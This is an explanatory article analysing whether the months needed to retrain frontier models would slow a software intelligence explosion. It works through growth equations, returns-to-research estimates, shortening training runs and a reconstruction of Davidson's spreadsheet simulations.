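# Retraining time in models of a software intelligence explosion

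## What retraining is and why it could slow an AI-driven acceleration

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster while the stock of computer chips stays the same. "Software" here covers everything behind AI progress apart from the chips: the design of the neural network, the algorithm that trains it, the training data, and the programs that developers wrap around a finished model. Researchers disagree about whether such a period could happen, and part of the disagreement is about calendar time. Many improvements to AI software have no effect until someone uses them to train a new model. This step is called retraining, and it takes months for a leading model.

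The question has become less remote as AI systems have taken on more AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI company Anthropic on how much of its research and development AI systems carried out while people gave only broad oversight. That share was 1% in March 2026 and had reached 26% by August. Full automation, when AI systems can do every task in AI software research, is still some way off. Some authors call systems that reach this point ASARA, for "AI systems for AI R&D automation".

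### Training a model and running it

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights in two main phases. In pretraining, the network works through an enormous body of text, predicting each next fragment, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to make those predictions slightly better. This produces a base model, which contains a lot of information but doesn't reliably answer questions or carry out instructions. In post-training, developers fine-tune the base model on examples of good responses and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely.

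A training run is the continuous computation that sets a model's weights, and the relevant measure here is its length in days or months. Developers choose the architecture and most of the data before a pretraining run begins, so a good idea that comes up during the run usually has to wait for the next one.

Running a model after it has been trained is called inference, and each copy needs only a tiny fraction of the computing power that went into training. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for Forethought, a small research organisation, roughly estimates that enough chips to train a frontier model of that time could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second.

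### Which improvements have to wait

Some software improvements require a new training run. A new architecture, for example, has no effect until someone trains a network that uses it, and the same is true of a better pretraining algorithm or a different mix of pretraining data.

Some improvements can be made to an existing model. Better prompts, access to tools such as a web browser, and better scaffolding (the surrounding program that lets a model work through a long task in steps) take effect immediately. Engineers can also make inference more efficient without further training by writing faster serving code or by quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note on the retraining problem, treats prompting, tool use, scaffolding and quantization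 as improvements that apply instantly, and adds fine-tuning with a "perhaps". That qualification is reasonable because fine-tuning, like reinforcement learning, is a form of training and takes time, though both start from weights that a developer already has.

Gains in training efficiency (how little computation it takes to train a model to a given level of capability) have to wait for a new training run, and so do some gains in runtime efficiency (how little computation it takes to run a model). Suppose researchers find a way to get the same performance from a network half the size. Running it takes half as much computation. Training it takes about a quarter as much, because under the scaling rule that Google DeepMind published in 2022, a network half the size also needs only half the data. The discovery improves both kinds of efficiency, but developers get neither gain until they train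 the smaller network.

### The feedback loop with chips held fixed

Under full automation, the researchers are AI systems running on the developer's chips. If they find a way to run the same system with half the computation, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, who then look for the next improvement. The number of researchers can therefore grow without new factories or hardware deliveries.

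The AI research workforce could be large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough inference capacity to generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million if we allow for a tenfold error either way. This assumes that AI systems of expert quality would need about as much computing power to run as today's.

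A growing workforce does not guarantee accelerating progress, because researchers make the easy improvements first and the remaining ones take more work. Eth and Davidson illustrate these two opposing effects with a toy example in which all progress consists of writing papers. Each AI researcher writes one paper a month, and a certain number of papers doubles runtime efficiency, which doubles the number of researchers the chips can run. The example starts with one researcher, and the first doubling takes two papers.

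| Efficiency doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed, slowing case | Months taken | Papers needed, accelerating case | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.125 |

In the slowing case, each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last. The workforce only doubles, so each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before and progress keeps slowing. In the accelerating case, each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers while the workforce still doubles, so it takes three quarters as long as the one before. The first doubling takes two months, so the toy model goes through infinitely many doublings in 2 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 8 months. At the tipping point between the two cases, the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time (2, 4, 8 and so on), so every doubling takes two months and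 growth is exponential.

### The growth equation

Most quantitative work on the subject uses a continuous version of the same contest. The economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy, and as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, recount, others have since applied it to computer hardware, agriculture and medicine. In the notation used here it reads:

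dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the level of AI software, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. E is the amount of effective research labour at a given moment, and c is a constant that fixes the units. The exponent λ (lambda) expresses how well research runs in parallel. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed, because they duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results, which economists call "stepping on toes". The exponent β (beta) expresses how much harder improvements become to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate of software, c · A^(−β) · E^λ. When β is above zero, a research staff of constant size therefore makes slower and slower proportional progress as A rises.

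Full automation adds a second relation, E = kA, with k a constant, so research labour is now proportional to the software it runs on. This holds almost exactly for improvements in runtime efficiency, since doubling the efficiency doubles the number of copies. Improvements in training efficiency give the developer a more capable model instead of more copies, and Chan and colleagues admit that it is "potentially questionable" to assume research labour still rises in proportion. Eth and Davidson deal with this by defining one software doubling as any improvement that helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies would. The proportionality then holds by definition, but the difficulty is now in working out how many doublings a given gain in capability is worth.

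Substituting kA for E gives

growth rate of A = C · A^(λ−β)

where C is another constant. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate goes up as software gets better, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. Writing r = λ/β, the condition for acceleration is r > 1.

This ratio, r, is known as the returns to research. When λ = 1, r = 1/β, and integrating the original equation shows that A^β grows in proportion to cumulative research effort. Doubling that effort therefore multiplies A by 2^(1/β), which is r software doublings. For other values of λ, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research labour when both grow at steady exponential rates, and researchers use this relationship to estimate r from historical data. In the papers example, r is about 0.63 if the number of papers per doubling triples, and about 1.7 if it rises by half.

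Researchers have not settled whether the real value of r exceeds 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used the number of published papers to measure research effort and obtained central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. For two of the three fields, the 90% interval extends below 1. They also point out that AI research needs computation for experiments, and that this computation would not grow if the number of chips is fixed. On one standard assumption about how labour and experiments combine, accounting for this cuts every estimate to a third, which puts them all below 1. If that is right, there is no software intelligence explosion for retraining to slow down. People debating retraining assume that r is above 1, at least for a while, and even those who defend this assumption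 expect r to fall eventually as software approaches physical limits.

One more quantity is useful, because r does not directly give the speed of the acceleration. Let N be the number of software doublings needed before the pace of software progress itself doubles. From the growth-rate formula, each doubling of A multiplies the pace by 2^(λ−β). After N doublings the pace has risen by a factor of 2^(N(λ−β)), and setting this equal to 2 gives N = 1/(λ−β). With λ = 1, β is simply 1/r, so

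N = 1/(1 − 1/r) = r/(r − 1)

If r is 1.25, N is 5, so software has to double five times, a 32-fold improvement, before progress is twice as fast. N is 2 if r is 2, and 11 if r is 1.1. The lower N is, the more sharply progress accelerates.

Forethought's central estimate of N is about 5, with a range from 2 to more than 10, and that figure recurs throughout the literature on retraining. It is less certain than its frequent use suggests. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which implies an N of about 2.6. (A λ above 1 is odd, since it means that extra researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way.) *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) also gives 5 as a rough median. Yet the formula gives an N of 20 for the paper's median parameters, which include a λ of 0.6 and a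 further discount because labour is only one input to research. N is the reciprocal of a small difference between two uncertain numbers, so modest changes in either one change N a lot.

### The retraining objection

Because E is proportional to A at every instant in the equation, an improvement makes the whole AI workforce more productive as soon as someone finds it. This is nearly true of a better prompt or faster serving code, but when someone finds a new architecture, the AI researchers are still copies of the old model until a new one has finished training. Forethought puts the length of a frontier training run at about three months, and Chan and colleagues put it at three months or more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that the length of these runs had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020.

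Three months is a long time in these models. In one of Eth and Davidson's illustrative scenarios, r = 3 and the first software doubling takes one month. The next doublings take 19 days, 12 days, 7.6 days and 4.8 days. If the series continues indefinitely, it adds up to about 81 days. The equation therefore reaches infinite software progress before a developer could have trained a single new model with the first month's discoveries.

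Retraining time also limits milder scenarios, though less severely. When Forethought published its note in March 2025, new frontier models were arriving every one to two years, so a three-month training run was a minor part of the cycle. Suppose that research takes twelve months and training then takes three. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the cycle shrinks from 15 months to 4.2, which is only 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast research would leave a three-month cycle, five times faster than before. This calculation overstates the slowdown, because developers keep doing research during a training run. But whatever they learn about pretraining in those months can only go into the next model.

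Chan and colleagues note that existing estimates of r for AI research rest on measurements of training efficiency. Most of these efficiency improvements require a new training run. The evidence that returns are high enough for an explosion is therefore mostly evidence about gains that an AI workforce could not use immediately.

Ho and Whitfill object more broadly that the equation puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. A sudden, enormous increase in researchers therefore produces enormous progress almost at once, whereas real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Training runs are the longest single wait. Developers could use gains in training efficiency to shorten them from three months, and could make some progress without a new run through post-training and more efficient inference on an existing base model.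 Chan and colleagues mention both possibilities and conclude that it is unclear how far either can go.

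## Spending efficiency gains on shorter training runs

The length of a training run depends on how much computation it uses and how many chips share the work. More efficient training lets a developer get an equally good model from less computation, and so in less time. The main reply to the retraining objection is that if AI systems keep improving training efficiency, developers can use part of each improvement to shorten the run, so the wait for the next model shrinks as research speeds up.

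### Two uses for the same gain

With a fixed stock of chips, the effective compute behind a model is

effective compute = training efficiency × number of chips × length of the run

Suppose a training run takes two months and researchers then double training efficiency. The developer can train for two months again on the same chips and get a model with twice the effective compute, which should be more capable. Or it can stop after one month with a model about as good as the last one. It can also choose a run length in between, in which case the factor by which the run gets shorter, multiplied by the factor by which effective compute grows, equals the efficiency gain.

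In their report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson imagine that training runs start at two months and that training efficiency then improves 30-fold. The developer could cut the run to a third of its length, about 20 days, and still train a model with ten times the effective compute. If every later generation brought the same gain and the developer split it the same way, the runs would last about 60 days, 20 days, 7 days, 2 days and so on, and an infinite series of them would take three months in total.

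A footnote to the report gives the general version. Let each run take k times as long as the one before, with k below 1. The total time in training, over any number of runs, then never exceeds

length of the first run ÷ (1 − k)

If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes k times as long as the one before, total training time stays below 20 months when k is 0.9 and below 8 months when k is 0.75. Research between runs adds to this time. Eth and Davidson conclude that the need to train new systems would probably delay a software intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

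Their main text states the condition more loosely, requiring only that each run be somewhat faster than the last, which isn't quite enough. If the nth run lasts 2/n months, the runs take two months, one month, two thirds of a month, half a month and so on. Each run is shorter than the one before and the lengths approach zero, yet the total grows without limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical analysis of AI systems that improve their successors, makes this point about the argument and adds that run lengths would be expected to stop falling at some finite value anyway. A constant ratio k does keep the total finite. It is harder to tell whether developers could sustain one, because every cut in training time uses up efficiency gains that could have made the AI researchers better.

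An explosion needs r above 1 and k below 1 at the same time. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that keeping r above 1 might rule out ever shorter training runs, and they call the training bottleneck an open question. Taking all the obstacles together, they put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60% if hardware stays constant and nobody steps in to slow progress.

### One extra doubling

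In a research note on retraining that Forethought labels as rough, Davidson tried to estimate how much of the efficiency gains shorter training runs would use up. The note treats AI progress as a loop in which researchers improve the software and then retrain the AI. To double the pace of the whole loop, both steps have to take half as long.

N is the number of software doublings needed to halve the length of the research step. Halving the training step takes one more doubling, which the developer uses to train an equally capable model with half the computation, and therefore in half the time. So the overall pace doubles after N + 1 software doublings instead of N. The central estimate of N is five, so the pace doubles after six software doublings. In a very aggressive scenario where N is 1, it doubles after two.

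If the count is right, retraining cannot stop the acceleration, because N + 1 is finite whenever N is, and it adds relatively little time unless progress was going to accelerate very sharply. Davidson estimates that it adds about 20% when N is 5.

That percentage is easy to check. If the pace doubles every N doublings, each doubling takes 2^(−1/N) as long as the one before, and after N of them the doubling time has halved. The whole infinite series then takes

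first doubling time ÷ (1 − 2^(−1/N))

The table gives this total with and without the extra doubling, in units of the first doubling time, which is the same in both cases.

| N without retraining | Total time | N with retraining | Total time | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2 | 3.4 | 71% |
| 2 | 3.4 | 3 | 4.8 | 42% |
| 5 | 7.7 | 6 | 9.2 | 19% |
| 10 | 14.9 | 11 | 16.4 | 10% |

So the arithmetic behind "about 20%" holds. In every row, the delay is about 1.4 times the first doubling time. If the first doubling takes a month, retraining adds roughly six weeks whatever N is. Those six weeks are a larger share of the total in the aggressive scenarios only because the rest of the process is so short.

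The percentage therefore depends on N, which nobody knows well. Chan and colleagues' averages imply an N of about 2.6, which would make the delay 34%. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data and assumptions in this debate are shakier than most people realise, and every estimate of N has that weakness.

### A year of research and three months of training

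Take again the cycle of twelve months of research followed by three months of training, and suppose that N is 5. If a developer puts every efficiency gain into capability, research time halves after every five doublings, but training always takes three months. If the developer instead follows Davidson's count and puts one doubling in six into shortening training, research time and training time both halve after every six doublings.

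| Software doublings so far | Cycle with all gains in capability (months) | Cycle with one gain in six in training time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 + 3 = 15 | 12 + 3 = 15 |
| 6 | 5.2 + 3 = 8.2 | 6 + 1.5 = 7.5 |
| 12 | 2.3 + 3 = 5.3 | 3 + 0.75 = 3.75 |
| 18 | 1.0 + 3 = 4.0 | 1.5 + 0.38 = 1.9 |
| 24 | 0.4 + 3 = 3.4 | 0.75 + 0.19 = 0.9 |

The first developer's cycle levels off towards three months, while the second developer's keeps halving. But after 12 doublings, a 4,000-fold improvement in software, the two cycles still differ by only about a month and a half. The second developer's cycle drops below one month after 24 doublings, a 17-million-fold improvement, and software may reach its limits well before then.

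The effect of faster research also depends on how the cycle is initially split between research and training. An assumption of twelve months of research fit the pace of releases in early 2025, but some companies have since released models more often. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind launched four Gemini 4 models on a faster schedule, and that its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, counts AI systems that help to build their successors among the main reasons for the lab's recent progress. Four releases need not mean four pretraining runs, since a developer can make several models from one base model. But if AI has already shortened the research step, training takes up a larger part of the cycle. Doubling the speed of research makes the whole cycle two thirds faster if research takes twelve months and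 training three, but only a third faster if each takes three months.

### Why the extra doubling costs more than it seems

Counting N + 1 is a problem because, in the growth equation, each software doubling makes the next one harder to find, whether the developer uses the first for capability or for speed. Davidson's sixth doubling adds nothing to the AI workforce, but it still uses up one of the easier discoveries.

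If N = 5 and λ = 1, then r is 1.25 and β is 0.8. After five doublings that all go into capability, the workforce is 32 times as productive and the research is 2^(5 × 0.8) = 16 times as hard, so the pace of research has doubled. Researchers then find a sixth doubling, which the developer uses to halve the training run. The workforce is still 32 times as productive, but the research is now about 28 times as hard, so the pace of research falls to 1.15 times its starting value.

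To halve the length of both steps, the developer needs ten doublings, nine for capability and one for training time. The workforce is then 512 times as productive and the research is 256 times as hard, so the pace has doubled. In general, with λ = 1, the overall pace doubles after 2N doublings instead of N + 1. The two counts are equal only when N is 1, because then ideas don't get harder to find. For other values of λ, the number is (1 + λ)N, so with the λ of 0.6 in Davidson and Houlden's median parameters, an N of five would mean eight doublings.

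This makes the delay much larger. Going from five to ten doublings raises the total time from 7.7 to 14.9 units, an increase of 93% instead of 19%. Going from five to eight raises it by 56%. Davidson's qualitative conclusion still holds, because (1 + λ)N is finite whenever N is finite. If software progress would accelerate without retraining, some division of the gains still keeps it accelerating with retraining.

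Spending too much of the gain on shorter runs can lengthen the whole cycle, however. In the 30-fold example, making the run three times shorter leaves a tenfold gain in capability. If r is 1.25, the research has meanwhile become about 15 times as hard, so it proceeds at about two thirds of its old speed. The cycle of twelve months' research and three months' training would then grow from 15 months to about 19. Putting the whole 30-fold gain into capability would shorten it to about 9 months. Both steps speed up equally, by a factor of 1.4, if the run is made only 1.4 times shorter, rather than three, and effective compute grows 21-fold.

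The same calculation quantifies Eth and Davidson's worry about r and k. A developer who repeated their split in every generation would see research accelerate only if r were above log 30 ÷ log 10, or about 1.48. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, before their correction for experiments, include values above and below this threshold.

It also matters when a developer starts cutting training time. If one doubling in ten goes into shorter training, the 15-month cycle falls to 7.5 months after ten doublings and 3.75 months after twenty (a millionfold improvement). If every doubling goes into capability, the cycle falls to 6 months after ten doublings and also reaches 3.75 months after twenty. Early on, research takes up most of the cycle, so better researchers shorten it more than a shorter training run would. It therefore makes sense for a developer to leave training time alone at first and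 start cutting it once it takes up a large part of the cycle.

A developer that spends an efficiency gain on a shorter training run may recover part of the progress it gives up. For example, discovering an equally good network half the size cuts the computation for training to about a quarter. If the developer cuts the run to a quarter of its length, it gives up the more capable model it could have trained, but it can run twice as many copies because the network is smaller. The AI workforce still grows, by half as many doublings as it would have without the shorter run. If every gain worked like this, the overall pace would double after 7.5 doublings for an N of 5, and the total time would rise by 47%. But some gains, such as a training algorithm that reaches the same result in fewer steps with a network of the same size, make training faster without changing the computation needed to run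 the model.

### Research that continues during training

Davidson points out that treating research and training as consecutive steps is a simplification, because research continues during training. In the cycle with 12 months of research and 3 months of training, this overlap removes most of the delay from training, because a developer can train one model while doing research for the next. Once research takes less time than training, the length of a run again limits how often new models can arrive, unless the developer divides its chips among several simultaneous runs.

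When the steps overlap, a lag remains. Suppose software doubles every month and a training run takes three months. When the new model finishes training, its training methods are three doublings old. If we count only gains that need retraining, the AI researchers are at best an eighth as productive as they would be if each discovery took effect at once. If training runs shorten in step with the doubling time, the lag stays at three doublings. Progress is then slower by a constant factor, but it still accelerates. If runs stay at three months, the lag grows, reaching 13 doublings when software doubles every week.

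Overlap also takes up chips, since those that train the next model can't run researchers at the same time.

The delay from retraining also depends on how long training runs last when full automation arrives. Davidson's count assumes that developers have been gradually shortening runs as software progress sped up. In a Davidson simulation where runs still take 100 days at full automation, retraining made the explosion take about three times as long.

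### Trading capability for speed

In Davidson's model, a developer can use a doubling of training efficiency either to double effective compute or to halve the length of a training run. This works only if the developer can keep all its chips doing useful work throughout the shorter run. Davidson warns that retraining could slow an intelligence explosion much more if training doesn't parallelise well enough.

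The trade also treats training efficiency as a single quantity that researchers can keep doubling by finding better methods. The evidence for this is mixed. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the computation needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. Relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. The article also argues that most of the improvement may come from better data rather than better algorithms.

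Better data can shorten a training run just as a better algorithm can, because the model learns as much from fewer examples, but someone has to produce that data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that once AI systems surpass humans, they can no longer rely on existing human work for high-quality data and will have to produce better data than any that exists. It predicts that this will slow an explosion but not stop it, partly because reinforcement learning can already produce better-than-human data.

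Generating training data also takes time, and more efficient training does not shorten it. If data generation took a month and developers could not speed it up in some other way, each cycle would last at least a month even if training became instantaneous. Developers could avoid this limit by generating data for the next model while the current one trains, but that would use chips that could otherwise run AI researchers or do the training.

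### Whether developers would make the trade

Davidson notes that developers normally use efficiency gains to train smarter models, and training runs have become longer since 2020. Even at the top of Epoch AI's range, where efficiency rises tenfold a year, it takes about 3.6 months to double. At that rate, using one doubling in six to shorten training would halve the length of a run every 22 months, and using one in ten would halve it every three years. Runs had been lengthening by a factor of 1.4 a year, which doubles their length in about two years. The gradual shortening in Davidson's analysis would therefore require this trend to reverse before full automation.

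Eth and Davidson think developers would have more incentive to shorten training runs during an explosion, because progress would be so fast that a model that took months to train would be outdated almost as soon as it was finished.

A developer that gives up capability for speed can also recover it later, because it keeps the more efficient training method. Suppose it has cut its runs from 60 days to 20. It can use the short runs to produce the AI researchers it needs, and later train for 60 days with the same method, getting three times the effective compute of a 20-day run. A company could train quickly for internal use and save a long run for a model it meant to sell. A competitor that always trained for 60 days would have the stronger model at first, but would have to wait longer to use its next discovery.

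### When N changes along the way

All of these totals assume that N stays the same through an unlimited number of doublings. N would probably rise, because r should fall as software approaches its limits. If r fell from 1.25 to 1.1, N would rise from 5 to 11. The overall pace would then double after 12 software doublings on Davidson's count, or after 22 if the growing difficulty of research is included (with λ = 1).

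A developer that wants to speed up both steps equally would then use one in every 22 doublings of training efficiency to shorten training runs, down from one in ten. If each generation brings five doublings, each run would be about 15% shorter than the last, instead of about 29%. Eth and Davidson's constant k therefore moves towards 1 as returns fall. Once r drops below 1, the developer can still shorten its training runs, but research slows down even if the developer puts every efficiency gain into capability.

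## A simulation in which automation arrives while runs still take months

Davidson's estimate of a 20% delay assumes that training runs are already much shorter when full automation arrives. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) also describes two small spreadsheet models by Davidson that drop this assumption and produce the threefold delay. Some figures in this "rough research note" contradict one another.

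### How the spreadsheets work

In the simulation, a developer has just trained the first AI that can fully automate AI research. The run took 100 days and used 1e29 FLOP (10^29 arithmetic operations). From then on, half of the chips run AI researchers looking for better training algorithms, and the other half continue training the AI.

This training, which Davidson calls continuous retraining, never stops or starts over. Each day's computation adds to a running total of effective training compute, and it counts for more when the algorithms are better. The AI's productivity as a researcher rises in proportion to the total. Better algorithms therefore make the total grow faster, which makes the AI researchers more productive, so they find the next improvements sooner. Continuous retraining assumes that training done with old algorithms keeps its value when the algorithms change, which would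 be hard to achieve with a new architecture.

The comparison model has no retraining, so improvements take effect at once, and according to the note all the chips work on research.

In both models, software starts out doubling about once a month, roughly ten times faster than in the past. Davidson explained the reasoning behind a tenfold speed-up in a 2023 talk at Anthropic. Epoch AI had found that training efficiency improved by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, doubling about every nine months, and Davidson saw a real possibility that full automation would fit ten years of such progress into one. The models assume the initial speed and calculate how long software then takes to reach infinity.

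Forethought reports these results, in months. The values of r follow from N when λ is 1.

| N | r | Without retraining | With retraining, 100-day first run | With retraining, 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion take 3 to 3.5 times as long if the first run takes 100 days, and 2 to 2.5 times as long if it takes 30 days. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs have become shorter beforehand or developers get large gains from post-training and runtime efficiency, which the retraining model leaves out.

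### Rebuilding the model

The note describes the model in enough detail to reconstruct it. The equations below are a reconstruction, not Davidson's spreadsheet, and so are all the results derived from them. For N = 3:

dR/dt = F/60

A = R^1.5

dF/dt = A/200

R is cumulative research, A is the efficiency of the training algorithms, and F is effective training compute, which also measures the productivity of the AI researchers. All three start at 1, and time is in days. The 60 is the number of days that half the chips would need to double cumulative research if the AI never improved. The 200 is the number of days that half the chips would need to repeat the original run's computation. The 1e29 FLOP cancels out because only the ratio of new training to old training matters.

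| Day | Efficiency of algorithms (A) | Effective training compute (F) | Davidson's figure for F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 52 | 13 | 13 |
| 300 | 1,000 | 160 | not given |

The reconstruction closely matches the figures in the note's table and settles one of the contradictions. The note's text gives a 100-fold rise in effective training compute after 200 days, while its table shows a 13-fold rise. The table is right, since F reaches 100 only around day 285 in the reconstruction.

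F goes to infinity after 454 days, or about 15 months, compared with Davidson's 16. Without retraining, productivity is A, so the first equation becomes dR/dt = A/60 and the explosion takes 120 days, or about four months, compared with Davidson's five. Davidson's times are also a little longer for the other values of N, probably because a spreadsheet moves forward in discrete time steps.

Retraining also roughly triples the time AI productivity takes to rise a thousandfold, from 108 days to 347, so the slowdown does not depend on following the curve all the way to infinity.

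The note's tables don't include Forethought's central estimate of N, which is 5. With N at 5 and the other inputs unchanged, the reconstruction gives 29 months with retraining and 8 months without it.

Retraining does not change the condition for an explosion in this model. Dividing the third equation by the first shows that F eventually grows in proportion to R^((r+1)/2), rather than R^r as it would without retraining. The total time is finite in both cases if r is above 1.

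### Old computation and the research budget

Retraining could slow progress in the model for two reasons. Half the chips are used for training, so fewer AI researchers can run. The AI also improves more slowly than its algorithms do, because most of its training took place before the latest improvements.

The second effect is large in the first few months. During the first 60 days, training on half the chips adds only 30% to the physical computation that has gone into the model. The algorithms are on average about twice as efficient over that period as they were in the original run, so this adds 60% to effective training compute. By day 60 the algorithms are 3.4 times as efficient as at the start, but the AI researchers are only 1.6 times as productive. The original 100 days of training soon matter little, but the gap between algorithmic efficiency and productivity keeps widening because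 the algorithms improve faster than new training can make use of them.

The published threefold slowdown seems to come entirely from this second effect. According to the note, software would take 35 days to double "in both cases" if the AI never improved. The reconstruction gives the same figure when half the chips are used for research. If all of them were, as the note says is true of the comparison model, the doubling would take about 18 days and software would reach infinity in two months. Davidson's figure of five months is much closer to the four months it would take with half the chips. The comparison model therefore seems to use as many chips for research as the retraining model.

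If the comparison model really used all the chips for research, its explosion would take about two and a half months instead of five. Retraining would then make the explosion take more than six times as long, rather than three times as long.

| Version of the model, for N = 3 | Months to infinity in the reconstruction |
|---|---|
| No retraining, all chips on research | 2 |
| No retraining, half the chips on research | 4 |
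| Continuous retraining, 100-day first run | 15 |
| Continuous retraining, 30-day first run | 9 |
| Continuous retraining, 10-day first run | 5 |

So halving the research budget doubles the time from two months to four, and the lag in training then nearly quadruples those four months. Dividing the chips differently would hardly help, since the total is still about 15 months with 60% of them on research and 40% on training.

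The note's two results tables also define N differently. The first uses the usual definition, but the heading of the second gives the definition of r. That heading is a mistake, because a higher r should make the explosion faster, but in both tables the time gets longer as N rises, and the two tables give the same times without retraining. N therefore has its usual meaning throughout.

### Training each model from scratch

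Continuous retraining is a generous assumption, because each improvement helps training from the next day and no earlier training is wasted. Ege Erdil, one of the researchers behind *Estimating Idea Production*, made a version of the model in which developers have to retrain each new AI system from scratch. Forethought mentions this version in one sentence and gives no results.

The reconstruction gives a rough idea of how much difference this makes, though Erdil may have set up the problem differently. In this scenario, all the chips do research for the first 45 days. After that, half of them train models one after another, each from scratch and with the best algorithms known when its run begins, and the AI researchers switch to each model when its run ends. The first run lasts 90 days and each later one is 11% shorter than the one before, which is close to the best constant rate for N =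 3. Each model is then 1.8 times as productive as the previous one. Software reaches infinity after about 28 months, nearly twice as long as with continuous retraining and seven times as long as with no retraining on the same research budget.

If runs still took 90 days, progress would continue to accelerate but could not reach infinity in finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves this limit for any feedback loop with a fixed delay.

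Starting from scratch is slow because the new model has to beat one that already has 100 days of training behind it. By day 60 of the simulation, the algorithms are 3.4 times better, so the developer could train an equally good model in 29 days using all its chips. A model twice as good would take 59 days, with no chips left for research during that time.

In the 2023 talk, Davidson gave an example in which shortening the run looks much easier. A developer whose AI researchers have made training 10,000 times more efficient could train for one month instead of three and still get a 3,333-fold improvement. But in the simulation with continuous retraining, the algorithms take nearly a year to become 10,000 times better, and by then much of the delay has already happened.

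### Why the two estimates differ

When N is 3, retraining lengthens the explosion by about 30% in Davidson's theoretical analysis and by more than 200% in the spreadsheets. Davidson attributes the difference to the length of training runs at full automation.

When software progress is ten times faster than today, a 100-day training run has already shrunk to 10 days in the theoretical analysis but still takes 100 days in the spreadsheets. Davidson therefore considers the spreadsheets more realistic if full automation arrives suddenly, before developers have shortened their runs, and the theoretical analysis more realistic if it arrives gradually.

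The reconstruction supports this explanation. With a 10-day first run and N = 3, the explosion takes 5.3 months instead of 3.9. This increase of about a third is close to the 30% from the theoretical analysis.

The close match is partly coincidental, however. In the retraining model, the AI's total training keeps growing, while in the comparison model it never exceeds the original run. By the end, the retrained AI has had 3.3 times its original physical computation if the first run took 100 days, and nine times if it took 10 days. This extra training offsets some of the delay from retraining. If the first run lasts five days or less, the explosion even finishes sooner with retraining than without it, which makes no sense as an estimate of how much time retraining adds.

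The total time also falls more slowly than the run length, roughly in proportion to its square root, because faster training speeds up only one of the two steps in the loop. Cutting the first run by 70%, from 100 days to 30, therefore saves only about 40% of the total time.

### Sudden and gradual automation

Davidson's earlier work suggests that automation would be gradual. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Davidson simulated the path from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. The median time was three years. The simulation covers the whole economy and includes growing investment, so it is only a loose guide to the automation of AI research. Anthropic's figures for its own research and development rose steeply during 2026, which suggests that automation could be faster.

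Three years would give developers time to adapt. To cut runs from 100 days to 10 in that time, they would have to halve run length about every 11 months, though runs have recently been getting longer.

Gradual automation does not by itself make training runs shorter. A developer that cuts its runs from 100 days to 10 trains each model on a tenth of the computation, so it needs algorithms ten times more efficient to reach full automation. Even at the fastest rate in Epoch AI's range, that takes a year, or less if AI is already speeding up the research. Shorter runs make the explosion itself faster but full automation later, so some of the delay now comes before the explosion instead of during it.

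A developer that wants to be first to full automation therefore has good reason to use a long run for the model that achieves it, even if it has seen automation coming for years. It would then start the explosion in the same position as the developer in Davidson's spreadsheets, and a slowdown of three times or more would be a better guide than 20%, at least for improvements that need retraining. Similarly, in the 2023 talk, Davidson expected retraining to "slow down progress a lot" if AI development stayed within the current paradigm, but did not think it ruled out very rapid progress.

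## How other takeoff models handle training time

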